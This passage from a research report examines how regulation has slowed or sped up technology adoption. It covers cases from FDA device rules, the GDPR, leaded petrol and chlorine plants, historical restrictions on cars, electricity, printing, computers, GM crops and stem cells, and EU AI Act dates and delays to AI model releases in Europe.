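Safety surprisingly improved after the move to Class I, which Rogers attributes to legal liability. Companies that sold Class II devices could often defend themselves in court by pointing to their compliance with FDA rules, and they lost that defence when the rules were removed. The improvement was greatest among large companies, which have more to lose in court. In 2015 the FDA deregulated a different group of devices, whose makers did not have this defence, and safety did not change.

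The evidence on moving devices from Class III to Class II is less reassuring. Estimated hospitalisations rose, although the estimate is imprecise, and device types on the market for less than about 30 years tended to have a larger share of serious incidents afterwards. The FDA also chose devices it considered relatively safe, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of removing review from new or dangerous products.

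The price result is less certain than the table suggests. It covers 15 device types, which Rogers matched to medical procedures using a language model. When human coders did the matching and more device types were included, prices fell by about 13 per cent. The study also does not directly measure how many patients got the devices, so it is evidence more about producers than about use.

### The first firm to seek approval

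Regulation burdens the first company to seek approval for a new kind of device more than those that follow. Ariel Stern of Harvard Business School used 30 years of FDA data to compare each pioneer with the next company to bring out the same kind of product. The pioneers spent about 34 per cent longer in the approval process, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The delay uses up 16 to 21 per cent of the time a pioneer could expect to have the market to itself, and costs about 7 per cent of the product's expected lifetime revenue.

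Some of the extra time is probably unavoidable, because reviewers know less about new kinds of device. But the pioneer also bears the burden of producing knowledge that its competitors then use. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* points out that regulators can publish guidance after the first approval, which makes the process easier for later applicants. Each company therefore has a reason to let another go first, and Stern found that small developers were less likely to be pioneers. Publishing guidance earlier would reduce the disadvantage of going first without lowering safety standards.

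The evidence from Europe is weaker. The EU tightened its requirements for devices in 2017, and in one survey 81 per cent of respondents called the new regulation challenging. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that, until recently, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation rested on companies' own reports. The review describes a 2026 economic model in which a longer assessment uses up more of a device's patent life. In that model, three more years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort for the EU market by about 13 per cent. This estimate comes from a simulation, and its size depends on the model's inputs.

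### Apps after the GDPR

The GDPR took effect in May 2018. It requires developers to protect users' data and, in many cases, to get consent before using it, which raises costs and can reduce income from advertising. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing every quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect. By the end of 2018, the number available had fallen by about a third.

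Users lost little from these exits, because the apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3 per cent of total usage. The fall in new apps could matter much more. Janßen and colleagues estimate that 47 per cent fewer apps entered the store after the law took effect.

The harm from having fewer new apps depends on whether developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they can, they will drop the weak ones, and people will use the remaining new apps almost as much as they would have used the full set. If they can't, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of good ones. The figures are closer to the second case. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 44 per cent, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40 per cent. Usage of new apps, which Janßen and colleagues infer from the number of user ratings, fell by 32 per cent, or 45 per cent after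 adjusting for the growing number of Android users.

They then used a model of the app market to estimate that, if entry stayed at its lower level, the benefit consumers get from apps would fall by 32 per cent in the long run. That estimate leaves out any privacy benefit that users don't consider when they choose apps. The share of new apps asking for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to contacts or location, fell from about 50 to 44 per cent, partly continuing an earlier trend.

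The study's weakness, as Janßen and colleagues acknowledge, is that it has no untreated comparison group. The law covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is. In the year after it took effect, 42 per cent of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with 38 to 50 per cent of those by developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. These similar rates could mean that the law affected developers everywhere, or that something else removed apps from the store.

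Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think that Google caused the fall in the number of apps in its store. In December 2017 the company announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, then began its first large removal of outdated ones. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in March 2018, and about half a million more had gone by the end of April, before the GDPR took effect. The total number of apps in Apple's store did not fall in the same way.

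Other evidence suggests that the law also played a part. Apps that asked for sensitive permissions were about twice as likely to disappear within a quarter as those that did not, although Google had also been acting against apps that collected personal data without a privacy policy. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. The fall of a third in available apps therefore probably reflects both the law and Google's clean-up.

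The fall in entry is better evidence that the law did harm, because the number of new apps also halved in Apple's store, where Google's policies do not apply. However, entry had begun to fall on both platforms before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues argue that developers anticipated the law, but a maturing market with fewer gaps to fill could have produced the same pattern, and there is no unaffected region for comparison.

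If the law was the main cause, its effect looks more like a lasting loss than a delay. New apps entered Google's store at a rate of about 200,000 a quarter before the fall began and about 60,000 a quarter in 2020. However, the period up to 2020 is short for judging whether the change is permanent.

### Leaded petrol and the choice of when to invest

Environmental rules often try to speed up adoption by making an older technology more expensive to use. Refineries once added lead to petrol to raise its octane level cheaply, which keeps the fuel from igniting too early. The American government required unleaded petrol for new cars with catalytic converters from 1974, then limited the lead in leaded petrol. The limit was 1.1 grams per gallon in 1982, 0.5 in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986, and the government banned leaded petrol in 1996.

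Refineries needed other sources of octane, and one was a process called isomerisation. Kerr and Newell (2001), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, examined when 378 refineries installed it between 1971 and 1995. In their model, a refinery waits until the yearly gain from the equipment covers the cost of not waiting another year. Put simply, it invests when:

V ≥ rC + d

Here V is the yearly gain, C the price of the equipment, r the interest rate and d how much the price will fall over the next year. A small unit cost about $2.6 million in 1986. If the interest rate is 10 per cent and the price is falling by 5 per cent a year, the refinery should invest once the equipment earns it $390,000 a year. A stricter limit on lead raises V, so more refineries reach that point sooner. Kerr and Newell found that adoption rose as the limits became stricter.

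They also compared two forms of the rule. From late 1982 to the end of 1987, refineries could trade permits to use lead. From late 1979 to late 1982, and again from 1988, each refinery had to meet the limit itself. A refinery that could cut lead cheaply had more reason to invest under trading, because it could sell the permits it no longer needed. One with high costs could buy permits instead. Kerr and Newell found that the gap in adoption between low-cost and high-cost refineries was wider under trading. Trading therefore affected which refineries adopted the technology, and could delay adoption where it was expensive.

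According to Newell and Rogers, in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, the programme met its environmental goals, and did so sooner because refineries could save lead rights for later. They estimate that it cost hundreds of millions of dollars less than similar rules without trading or saving. Trading also made a strict rule easier to pass, according to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, because small refineries that could not afford new equipment could buy lead rights from others.

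The federal rules covered every American refinery, so the study had to compare periods and types of refinery. Other things changed over the same years. In 1981 the government ended oil price controls that had favoured small refineries, and many of them closed. Kerr and Newell chose isomerisation partly because these changes affected it less than other refinery equipment, but this did not remove the problem entirely.

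### Chlorine plants that closed

A cleaner technology can account for a growing share of an industry's capacity even if few firms switch to it. Manufacturers make chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water in one of three kinds of cell. Mercury cells can release a poison that builds up in living things, diaphragm cells contain asbestos, and membrane cells are the cleanest. Membrane cells accounted for less than 1 per cent of American capacity in 1975 and 20 per cent in 2001. The government tightened its rules on chlorine plants over the same period, but that timing alone does not show that the rules made manufacturers switch.

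Snyder, Miller and Stavins (2003), in *The Effects of Environmental Regulation On Technology Diffusion*, found little sign that regulation led existing plants to switch to membrane cells. Only eight of the 51 existing plants they studied did so. Plants using mercury cells faced the strictest rules but were no more likely to switch than plants using diaphragm cells. A requirement to publish toxic releases had no significant effect on switching.

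Closures did more to change the industry. If 10 of 50 plants use the clean technology and 10 plants using older technology close, the clean share rises from 20 to 25 per cent without anyone buying new equipment. Of the 55 plants in the study's analysis of closures, 21 shut down between 1976 and 2001.

Snyder and colleagues linked the closures to rules on chlorine users. The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out ozone-depleting chemicals made with chlorine, and a 1998 rule pushed paper mills towards other bleaches. In the main estimates, a typical plant had a 2 per cent chance of closing in any year. That chance was 15 percentage points higher for plants affected by the Montreal Protocol and 11 points higher for those affected by the paper rule. Stavins, one of the researchers, calls this a legitimate way for policy to work in *Policies Can Work In Strange Ways*, but one most politicians would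 probably rather not recognise.

The study recorded only eight adoptions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of the direct rules. Its estimate for the disclosure rule is consistent with anything from a quarter of the normal adoption rate to 19 times the normal rate. The link between closures and the rules on users is also fragile, because it is not statistically significant in two versions of the analysis that let the underlying risk of closure change over time.

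### Which rules slow adoption and which speed it up

Whether a rule speeds up or slows adoption depends less on how strict it is than on which technology it makes less valuable, the new one or the one it replaces. The lead limits were very strict, and they sped up the new technology by making the old way of producing octane less useful. The medical privacy laws restricted disclosure, which took away an advantage that electronic records had over paper, even though the penalties in some of them were mild. New Hampshire's law, for example, set damages at $50 per violation per day unless the harm was greater.

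Under any mandate, firms also need a realistic alternative. A refinery of any size could add an isomerisation unit to its existing plant at any time. Converting a chlorine plant meant stopping production, which may be why plants were less likely to convert when chlorine prices were high. If conversion costs too much, the rule may have no effect, or the plant may close.

Upfront costs matter most where new products come from small or inexperienced companies. After the FDA moved devices from Class III to Class II, applications rose by about 850 per cent among companies with the least experience of its procedures, and by about 50 per cent among those with the most. Uncertainty about the rules has a similar effect. More than a third of the German app developers said they did not know enough about the details of the GDPR, and the first companies to develop a new type of device have to apply for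 approval before there is any guidance.

When a technology connects its users, a rule can also do more damage than its direct effect, because each hospital that stays out makes the system less useful to its neighbours. For the same reason, a rule that gets users to join together, such as a common standard like GSM, can do more good. The experience of the health information exchanges suggests that privacy protection need not slow a technology's adoption if the same law also deals with the cost of adopting it.

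### Why a short study cannot show catch-up

Most of these studies compare groups while the rules still differ between them, often at one point on the adoption curve. The 24 per cent reduction in electronic records, for example, means that 38 per cent of hospitals adopted them instead of 50 per cent. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a growth rate of 0.5 a year and every hospital eventually adopts, a one-year delay would produce that gap. So would a 24 per cent reduction in the share of hospitals that ever adopt. Ten years later, the delay would leave a difference of less than half a percentage point, while the reduction in eventual adoption would leave one of about 24 points.

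Miller and Tucker's data end in 2005, when adoption was at 41 per cent. That is near the midpoint of such a curve, where a delay causes the largest gap in adoption. Their results could also reflect slower growth towards the same final level, which would fit the idea that hospitals no longer encouraged each other to adopt. Distinguishing these possibilities would require data from the years when nearly all hospitals not subject to a privacy law had adopted.

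A longer study has its own problem, because governments may change the rules during the period it covers. During the years that Miller and Tucker examined, states changed their medical privacy laws 19 times, and 15 of those changes reduced protection. If hospitals caught up after a state reduced protection, that would show the damage was reversible, but not that they would have caught up under the old law.

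Local studies also tend to miss effects on producers. A company that sells hospital software across the United States is unlikely to stop developing it because one state restricts the exchange of records, so hospitals in that state can still buy a good system if the law changes. A national or continental law might reduce what companies develop, leaving users with less to adopt if the law later changed. But such a broad law also affects the comparison group, as Janßen and colleagues found when they looked for apps that the GDPR had not affected.

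## Historical restrictions and what happened after they were lifted

When governments relaxed a restriction long ago, the history since then can show whether late adopters caught up. But the comparisons are weaker than in studies of recent rule changes, because there is seldom a control group and other events often coincided with the rule. What followed differed widely across six restrictions, on cars, electricity, printing, computers, crops and stem cell research.

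### Cars in Britain

The British Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that hauled loads along roads, but the law also covered the petrol cars that German engineers began to build twenty years later.

Estimates of the delay differ widely. *Rhodri Marsden's Interesting Objects* (2015), a newspaper column, quotes a writer who thought the Act had stopped British innovation in powered road transport for more than 25 years. *The growth of motor traffic* (1963), part of the Buchanan Report, an official study of traffic in towns, says only that the law held the car back "for a few years", and dates the first motor vehicle on British roads, an imported Benz, to 1888. Parliament freed light vehicles from the strictest rules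 in 1896, so the law could have delayed the petrol car by at most about eight years. The longer estimate makes sense only if steam carriages would otherwise have become popular, which nobody can know.

During those eight years the police enforced the law. Motor Sport's *Red flag* (1993) describes the prosecution of an early Benz owner, a Mr Arnold. The constable complained that nobody had been walking in front of the car, but did not mention a flag, apparently because the law no longer required one. The fines and costs came to more than £4, which a Benz owner could afford. But a car limited to walking pace had little advantage over a horse.

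The new law took effect on 14 November 1896. It raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour, which most local councils cut to 12, according to the Revs Institute, an American motoring archive. The encyclopedia article *Locomotives on Highways Act 1896* attributes the change partly to calls for a British car industry, prompted by progress in France and Germany. Foreign technology was also ready to use, since the Coventry manufacturer Harry Lawson had bought the British rights to Daimler's engine patents in 1895.

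France made more cars than Britain until the First World War. By the 1930s Britain had overtaken it as Europe's largest producer, and in 1950 it exported more cars than any other country. The Acts therefore delayed the British industry but caused no lasting loss of producers. They may not fully explain the slow start either, since Germany, where the petrol car originated, also made fewer cars than France before the war. Some American states also had red flag laws, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*, yet the United States became the world's largest producer.

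### Electricity in Britain

The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 was in force for less time but did more lasting harm. Gas companies had exploited their local monopolies, so Parliament wanted local authorities to supply electricity eventually. In the meantime, a private company could get permission to supply a district, but after 21 years the local authority could buy the business for the second-hand value of its equipment, paying nothing for its future profits.

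For a business that earns the same profit every year, the share of its present value that comes from profits after year T is:

share = 1 / (1 + r)^T

At a 5 per cent interest rate, 36 per cent of the value of constant profits comes after year 21 and 13 per cent after year 42. An investor in 1882 therefore risked losing more than a third of a successful company's value, minus whatever the old equipment sold for. If profits grew, the loss would be larger. A critic in Parliament called the rules more oppressive than any previously applied to an industry, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates.

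In 1888 Parliament extended the term to 42 years and required local authorities to pay for the company as a going concern. By then the government had granted 64 permissions to companies and 17 to local authorities, a minister said when asked why so little had come of them (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 February 1888 vol 322 c1226*). The money electrical companies raised also fits the idea that the Act was to blame. It fell from £2.16 million in 1882 to £91,000 in 1886, then rose to £635,000 in 1887, when investors expected the change, and £745,000 in 1888.

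But a financial scandal coincided with the Act, and *The False Start* (Kennedy and Delargy, 2025) attributes the slump mainly to that scandal. The leading company, Anglo-American Brush, sold licences for its street-lighting system to smaller firms across the country. Together they raised £1.2 million before 1883, more than three times what Thomas Edison had raised in the United States by 1886. In August 1882, the month Parliament passed the Act, Brush's directors paid out the licence fees as a special dividend. In December they asked shareholders for money to repay undisclosed bank loans. The shares collapsed, and by the end of 1885 all but one of the licensed firms had gone into liquidation. Their shareholders got back less than a tenth of their money.

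Determined companies could also avoid the Act, which gave local authorities power over cables under public streets. One company in Liverpool ran its cables over the roofs instead. It doubled its capital in 1887, the year before the law changed, and later sold out to the city at a profit. Kennedy and Delargy calculate that the 17 companies that local authorities bought before 1914 had earned their investors an average of 11.1 per cent a year, and conclude that fears of a forced sale were misguided. That conclusion goes too far, because all those sales took place after 1888, most of them by agreement, and so the returns do not show what investors would have received under the original terms.

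London had been slow even before the Act. In July 1878 a trade journal complained that Paris had electric light and London did not (Bowers, *The Rise of the Electricity Supply Industry*). In March 1888 a speaker in the House of Lords said that New York was ahead even though its companies had to lay their cables underground (Hansard, *HL Deb 05 March 1888 vol 323 cc139-48*). That costly construction rule evidently deterred investors less than the scandal and the threat of a forced sale did in Britain.

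After 1888 new supply companies formed quickly, but most of them lit wealthy parts of London at high prices. Britain had few good equipment makers left to help the suppliers find other uses for electricity. Between 1882 and 1888 American and German manufacturers had improved their generators and developed electric trams, while British ones struggled to survive. Even Newcastle's supply company, the most capable outside London, depended heavily on foreign equipment. Bad luck also weakened the British industry when William Siemens, who ran his family's British business and had just built an electric railway in Ireland, died in 1883 and his brother moved the electrical engineering work to Berlin.

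The reform therefore revived investment in electricity supply but not the manufacturers, even though it came after only six years. It also left local authorities in charge, which kept most networks small and their power expensive. The government did not begin a national grid until the 1920s. The rules that remained may have contributed as much to high British prices after 1888 as the ones Parliament had relaxed.

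### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

European printers were using movable type by the 1450s. Jewish printers produced Hebrew books in Istanbul from the late fifteenth century, and Christian printers worked there later. But Muslims did not open a press for books in Arabic script, which Ottoman Turkish used, until the 1720s.

The traditional explanation for why Ottoman Muslims adopted printing late is that two sultans forbade it. A newsletter article from Princeton University (2009) dates their edicts to 1485 and 1515, though it also mentions the interests of calligraphers, the economics of book production and readers' preference for manuscripts. In 1588 another sultan allowed merchants to import Arabic books printed in Europe, so readers could get some printed books long before local Muslims could print them.

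The Ottomans adopted new military technology quickly but waited almost three centuries to permit mass printing. *The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) attributes the delay to Ottoman rulers' dependence on religious authorities to persuade people that their rule was legitimate. Printing, unlike guns, threatened those authorities' influence, and a ruler who lost their support would have found it more expensive to govern and collect taxes. In Europe the Church had lost much of its power to legitimise rulers more than a century before printing began, so kings had less reason to restrict it. Coşgel and colleagues argue that the Ottomans permitted the press in the eighteenth century because by then they had other sources of legitimacy. Lobbying by scribes does not seem enough to explain the Ottoman delay, because the scribes of Paris held up printing there by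 only 20 years.

In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, the historian Schwartz (2017) doubts that the sultans banned printing. She traces the story of a ban to early modern Europeans who wanted to know why Ottomans did not print. Nineteenth-century Ottomans adopted the story, and twentieth-century historians repeated it until it became standard. If she is right, the case may have little to do with regulation. Rulers could still have discouraged printing without a formal ban, but the theory that they held it back would lack its main legal evidence.

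The low output after the sultan licensed a press in 1727 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the ban had held back eager readers. Printers in Istanbul produced only about 13,000 copies by 1800, or fewer than 200 a year, and were inactive for long periods. Readers and booksellers may have been content with manuscripts, or the licence may have been too narrow. According to Ayers's master's thesis, *Early Muslim Printing*, Muslims could not print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800, and those were probably the books with the largest market.

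Either way, the late start may have done harm that lasted even after presses became common. Broadstreet's *Ottoman Governance and Development*, a summary of research on the parts of Central and Eastern Europe that the empire ruled, argues that the delay in printing held back literacy and education there. But a region with few readers would also have attracted few printers, so the statistics may partly reflect low literacy delaying printing.

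### Computers in Brazil

Brazil restricted foreign computers to build up its own producers. From 1977 the military government reserved the market for small computers for Brazilian-owned companies and kept out nearly all imports. Foreign companies such as IBM could still make mainframes in Brazil, but not personal computers. The local companies mostly copied American designs.

Luzio and Greenstein (1993), in *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry*, measured how far these machines trailed foreign ones. Comparing average prices would not work, because computers were improving so quickly. They used a hedonic regression, which estimates how much each feature adds to the price. A simplified version is:

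ln(price) = a + b₁ ln(memory) + b₂ ln(disk size) + … + effect of the date

The last term shows how the price of a machine with fixed features changes over time. Luzio and Greenstein estimated it from a newspaper's price lists for 513 Brazilian models between 1984 and 1992, and compared it with similar US estimates.

A comparable machine cost 70 to 100 per cent more in Brazil. In 1985, Brazilian computers offered about the same value for money as American ones had in mid-1981, and by 1990 they were more than five years behind. Brazilian companies improved their products quickly throughout, but the lag still grew, so this was more than a fixed delay.

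Luzio and Greenstein also estimated what buyers lost. In a form that reproduces their figures, the calculation is:

loss = k × S × (1 + kε/2)

S is yearly spending on legal computers, and k is the proportion by which prices would have fallen with free imports. The price elasticity ε is 1.5, which Luzio and Greenstein took from American data. In 1984 Brazilians spent $126.5 million, and a comparable American machine cost 53.4 per cent of the Brazilian price, so k was 0.466 and the loss was about $80 million. The loss for 1984 to 1988 totalled $716 million, or 33 per cent of spending. Luzio and Greenstein lowered that share to nearly 20 per cent in the version published in 1995.

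Both figures exclude buyers who broke the law. By one estimate, smugglers supplied 65 per cent of the market by 1991. Large companies and government offices were easy to raid, so they bought Brazilian machines, while most individuals probably bought smuggled ones. The policy therefore reduced the use of good computers mainly in the organisations that might have gained most from them.

Fernando Collor became president in 1990 after promising to end the policy within about two years. Buyers put off purchases, and Brazilian companies cut prices and dropped their weakest products. Quality-adjusted dollar prices had been falling by just under 5 per cent a quarter, and the rate rose to 15 per cent. Prices fell by a further half between 1992 and 1996, according to Tigre and Botelho's *Brazil Meets the Global Challenge* (1999). By 1998 Brazil had 6.8 million personal computers, almost as many as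 China and India combined. It had about as many per head as Argentina, a richer country, so the years of protection do not seem to have left a lasting gap in use.

The end of the policy was only one reason for this growth. A currency reform in 1994 ended inflation of more than 2,000 per cent a year, which let companies plan their spending and shops offer credit. Prices were also falling worldwide. The price gap with other countries may already have been closing before the policy ended. Tigre and Botelho cite an estimate that Brazilian prices in 1989 were only 15 per cent above those in Britain and France.

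Most Brazilian hardware makers closed, sold out to foreign companies or moved into services, and employment in the industry fell from about 130,000 in 1988 to 100,000 in 1998. The main survivors had built systems for Brazilian banks, which had automated early because of high inflation and the size of the country. Many engineers from the protected companies later worked in internet businesses, which Tigre and Botelho consider a major reason the internet spread so quickly in Brazil.

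Economists still disagree about whether the policy was worthwhile. *The effect of industrial policies on the electronic sector in Brazil* (Batista, 2010) calls Brazil's record in this kind of industrial policy "dreadful" and cites its electronics exports as a good example. *Computer bargaining in Mexico and Brazil 1970-1990* (Beck) credits the government with developing local skills and limiting the power of foreign companies for more than a decade. Both may be right, because the engineers' skills outlasted the companies that had employed them.

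### Genetically modified crops in Europe

European restrictions on genetically modified (GM) crops have lasted much longer than Brazil's computer policy, and the main reform to loosen them has not yet taken effect. In the late 1990s EU governments stopped approving new GM crops for several years. A 2001 law then required a risk assessment and authorisation for each one, and since 2015 member states have also been able to ban cultivation in their own territory. EU farmers grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In the United States, GM varieties cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize, soya and cotton.

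The gap is large after a quarter of a century, but the law is not the only possible cause. Many European consumers disliked GM food and supermarkets avoided it, so farmers might have planted little even if approval had been easier. The same distrust led governments to regulate strictly, which makes this a clear example of policy endogeneity. Europe also grows little soya or cotton, two of the main GM crops. Its livestock farmers feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, so Europe uses far more GM crops than it grows.

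There are some signs that Europe lost producers. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and blamed a lack of acceptance in Europe, which may refer to hostile customers as well as hostile regulators.

Gene editing can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law also covered gene-edited plants. According to the European Commission, new rules entered into force in July 2026 and will apply from July 2028. They cover plants made by targeted mutagenesis, which changes DNA at a chosen place, and cisgenesis, which inserts genes from the same or a closely related plant.

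Under the new EU rules, plants with changes like those of conventional breeding will count as conventional once authorities verify their status. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment, authorisation and a GMO label, according to the European Commission's *New genomic techniques*. The legal site Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls this the most radical change to EU rules on GM organisms in three decades. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that the United States, Brazil and parts of Asia already had similar systems, and that campaign groups see the EU change as deregulation by the back door.

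The strict rules on gene-edited plants that now count as conventional will have lasted ten years from the court's ruling. Breeders outside the EU have developed new varieties in that time. The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* (2026) lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the products already available or well advanced there. European farmers may therefore be able to adopt finished varieties soon after 2028. If they do, the restriction will look like a delay for farmers, whatever its effect on European plant breeders. If few farmers plant them, public opposition will become a more likely explanation for the older gap as well.

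### Stem cell research in the United States

Researchers have used a proper comparison group to study only one of the six restrictions, the limits on American stem cell funding. In 1998 scientists first isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. In August 2001 President George W. Bush decided that federal money could support research only on cell lines that already existed. Research with private or state money remained legal.

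The 2001 policy was a restriction only compared with what scientists had hoped for. Since 1995 Congress had banned federal funding for research that created or destroyed human embryos. The previous administration had drawn up guidelines in 2000 to fund work on existing cell lines, but had not paid out any money. In an earlier version of their study, Furman and colleagues note that the policy permitted the first federal funding in this field.

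Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, counted how often scientists in each country cited key stem cell papers published before the decision. They used difference-in-differences, and their comparison group was papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that was discovered at about the same time.

After the decision, American scientists published 35 to 40 per cent fewer papers based on the stem cell papers than Furman and colleagues would have predicted. Most of the shortfall occurred between 2001 and 2003. Output recovered between 2004 and 2007, while the policy was still in force. President Obama lifted it in 2009.

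Scientists recovered by finding ways around the restriction. Those at elite universities made up nearly all the lost ground, which Furman and colleagues attribute to other sources of funding. Research with foreign co-authors also declined less than purely American research. The $3 billion that California voters approved for stem cell research in 2004 may also have helped. Researchers at less prestigious universities had fewer alternatives, so for some of them the decline lasted longer than it did nationally.

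The estimated fall in research is based on citations, so it would be too large if some scientists left out citations to the stem cell papers to avoid funders' attention. The results also do not show whether the policy delayed treatments for patients. The effect of lifting the policy would be hard to isolate by studying the years after 2009, because by then scientists could turn ordinary adult cells into cells much like embryonic ones, and many had moved to that method.

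### What helped countries recover

| Restriction | Effect on use | Effect on producers |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Acts, 1865–1896 | Delay of up to eight years for petrol cars | Late start, then full recovery |
| Electric Lighting Act, 1882–1888 | Delay, then slow and expensive growth | Lasting loss to American and German companies |
| Ottoman printing, to 1727 | Possible lasting gap, but the ban itself is in doubt | Very few presses before 1800 |
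| Brazil's computer reserve, 1977 to early 1990s | Delay of three to five years, then rapid growth | Sheltered at first, then mostly lost |
| EU rules on GM crops, since the late 1990s | Large gap in cultivation, cause disputed | Some research moved abroad |
| US stem cell funding, 2001–2009 | Effect on treatments unknown | Research fell, then recovered within six years |

Short restrictions did less harm on the whole, but a restriction's official length is a poor guide to the harm it did. The Locomotive Acts lasted 31 years, but for most of that time there were no petrol cars to buy. The original Electric Lighting Act lasted only six years, but in that time foreign companies learned to build complete power systems. A restriction seems to damage producers most when it is in force while their rivals are learning fastest.

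Users recovered more easily from restrictions when they could buy the technology from abroad. British drivers bought French and German cars, and Brazilian offices bought American computers. Mobile phone networks that started late also benefited from cheaper foreign equipment, though they took many years to catch up, and China received many older foreign medicines once it relaxed its rules. However, imports do not bring back domestic producers and may drive out those that remain, as happened to most of Brazil's computer makers.

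Producers needed people with the right skills. Coventry had engineers and workshops that could switch to making cars in 1896, while British electrical engineering had lost its best companies by 1888. American stem cell scientists kept working throughout the restriction. In Brazil, the skills survived but were more useful in banking systems and the internet than in making hardware.

Private and foreign substitutes, such as the cables over Liverpool's roofs, Brazil's smuggled computers and the private money for stem cells, also limited the damage while the rules were in force. Access varied. Elite universities found new funding more easily than others, but in Brazil the large organisations were the ones that could not avoid the law. Ottoman readers could import some printed books after 1588, but this did not lead to a local printing industry.

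### The limits of famous cases

These six cases cannot show how often restrictions cause lasting harm, because historians and journalists pick restrictions that make a good story. The red flag rule is famous because it looks absurd today. Few people write about rules that made no difference, or about bans on technologies that later proved useless. Six cases are also too few to show which conditions recovery depends on. American stem cell research, for example, had a mild restriction, strong skills, private money and foreign partners, and any one of these might have been enough for it to recover.

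Only the stem cell study uses a control group to estimate what would have happened without the rule. For the others, the best available comparison is with another country, such as Argentina for Brazil or France for Britain, and those countries differed in much more than the rule. Governments also often relax a restriction when a technology has improved or foreign success has made the disadvantages of waiting obvious, as Parliament did with cars. Adoption would probably have sped up around then anyway, so the repeal is likely to have caused only part of the growth that followed.

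Some of the restrictions also responded to real problems. Britain's gas companies had overcharged their customers. When Parliament restricted road engines, people feared they would cause fatal accidents, frighten horses and block narrow lanes. *Locomotive Acts* notes that all of these fears soon proved justified. The estimates of how long the law delayed the car do not count the accidents the law prevented.

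## AI model release dates and Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT

People use AI models over the internet, so a company can offer a new one in most countries on the same day. When a company skips a country or launches there later, researchers can measure the launch lag as they do for medicines. Too little time has passed to tell whether late users catch up, but researchers can count how often European rules have kept models out so far.

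### The European rules and their dates

Until 2025, the main EU law affecting AI models was the GDPR. Developers train models on large collections of text and images that include personal data, and the GDPR requires a legal basis for using that data. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 but applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Its strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, including those that companies use to screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan.

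The first high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. Europe's standards bodies had missed an April 2025 deadline for the technical standards companies needed to comply, according to Software Improvement Group's *A comprehensive EU AI Act Summary* (2026). The European Commission proposed postponing the duties in November 2025, according to the law firm Cooley. Lawmakers agreed to a postponement in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to begin. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates.

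| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on makers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and transparency rules for chatbots and AI-generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent |
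| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The amendment did not postpone the earlier bans or the duties on general-purpose models, as the law firm Steptoe points out.

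A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin in December 2027 is exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and to delay redesigns afterwards. Launches may rise before the deadline and fall after it even if the rules have no lasting effect, so a study that compares the months before and after could overstate the harm.

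### How often Europe had to wait

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these models, 11 per cent were released later in the EU than in the United States or not released in the EU at all. The equivalent figure for the UK was 7 per cent. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in the UK.

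These percentages combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived, and they give a minor model the same weight as a major one. The researchers therefore looked separately at whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The top model was never delayed in the UK and was delayed once in the EU, where the web app for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus arrived 71 days late. European software developers could build on that model through its programming interface from the first day.

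A 71-day delay has little effect on an adoption curve. If use grew as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa, the gap in use between the EU and the United States would peak at about 5 percentage points and then close. The typical European wait for a new medicine was about twice as long as this delay. But AI companies replace their models quickly, so 71 days may be a large part of a model's time as a leading model. The delay could therefore matter to a business whose American competitors already have the model.

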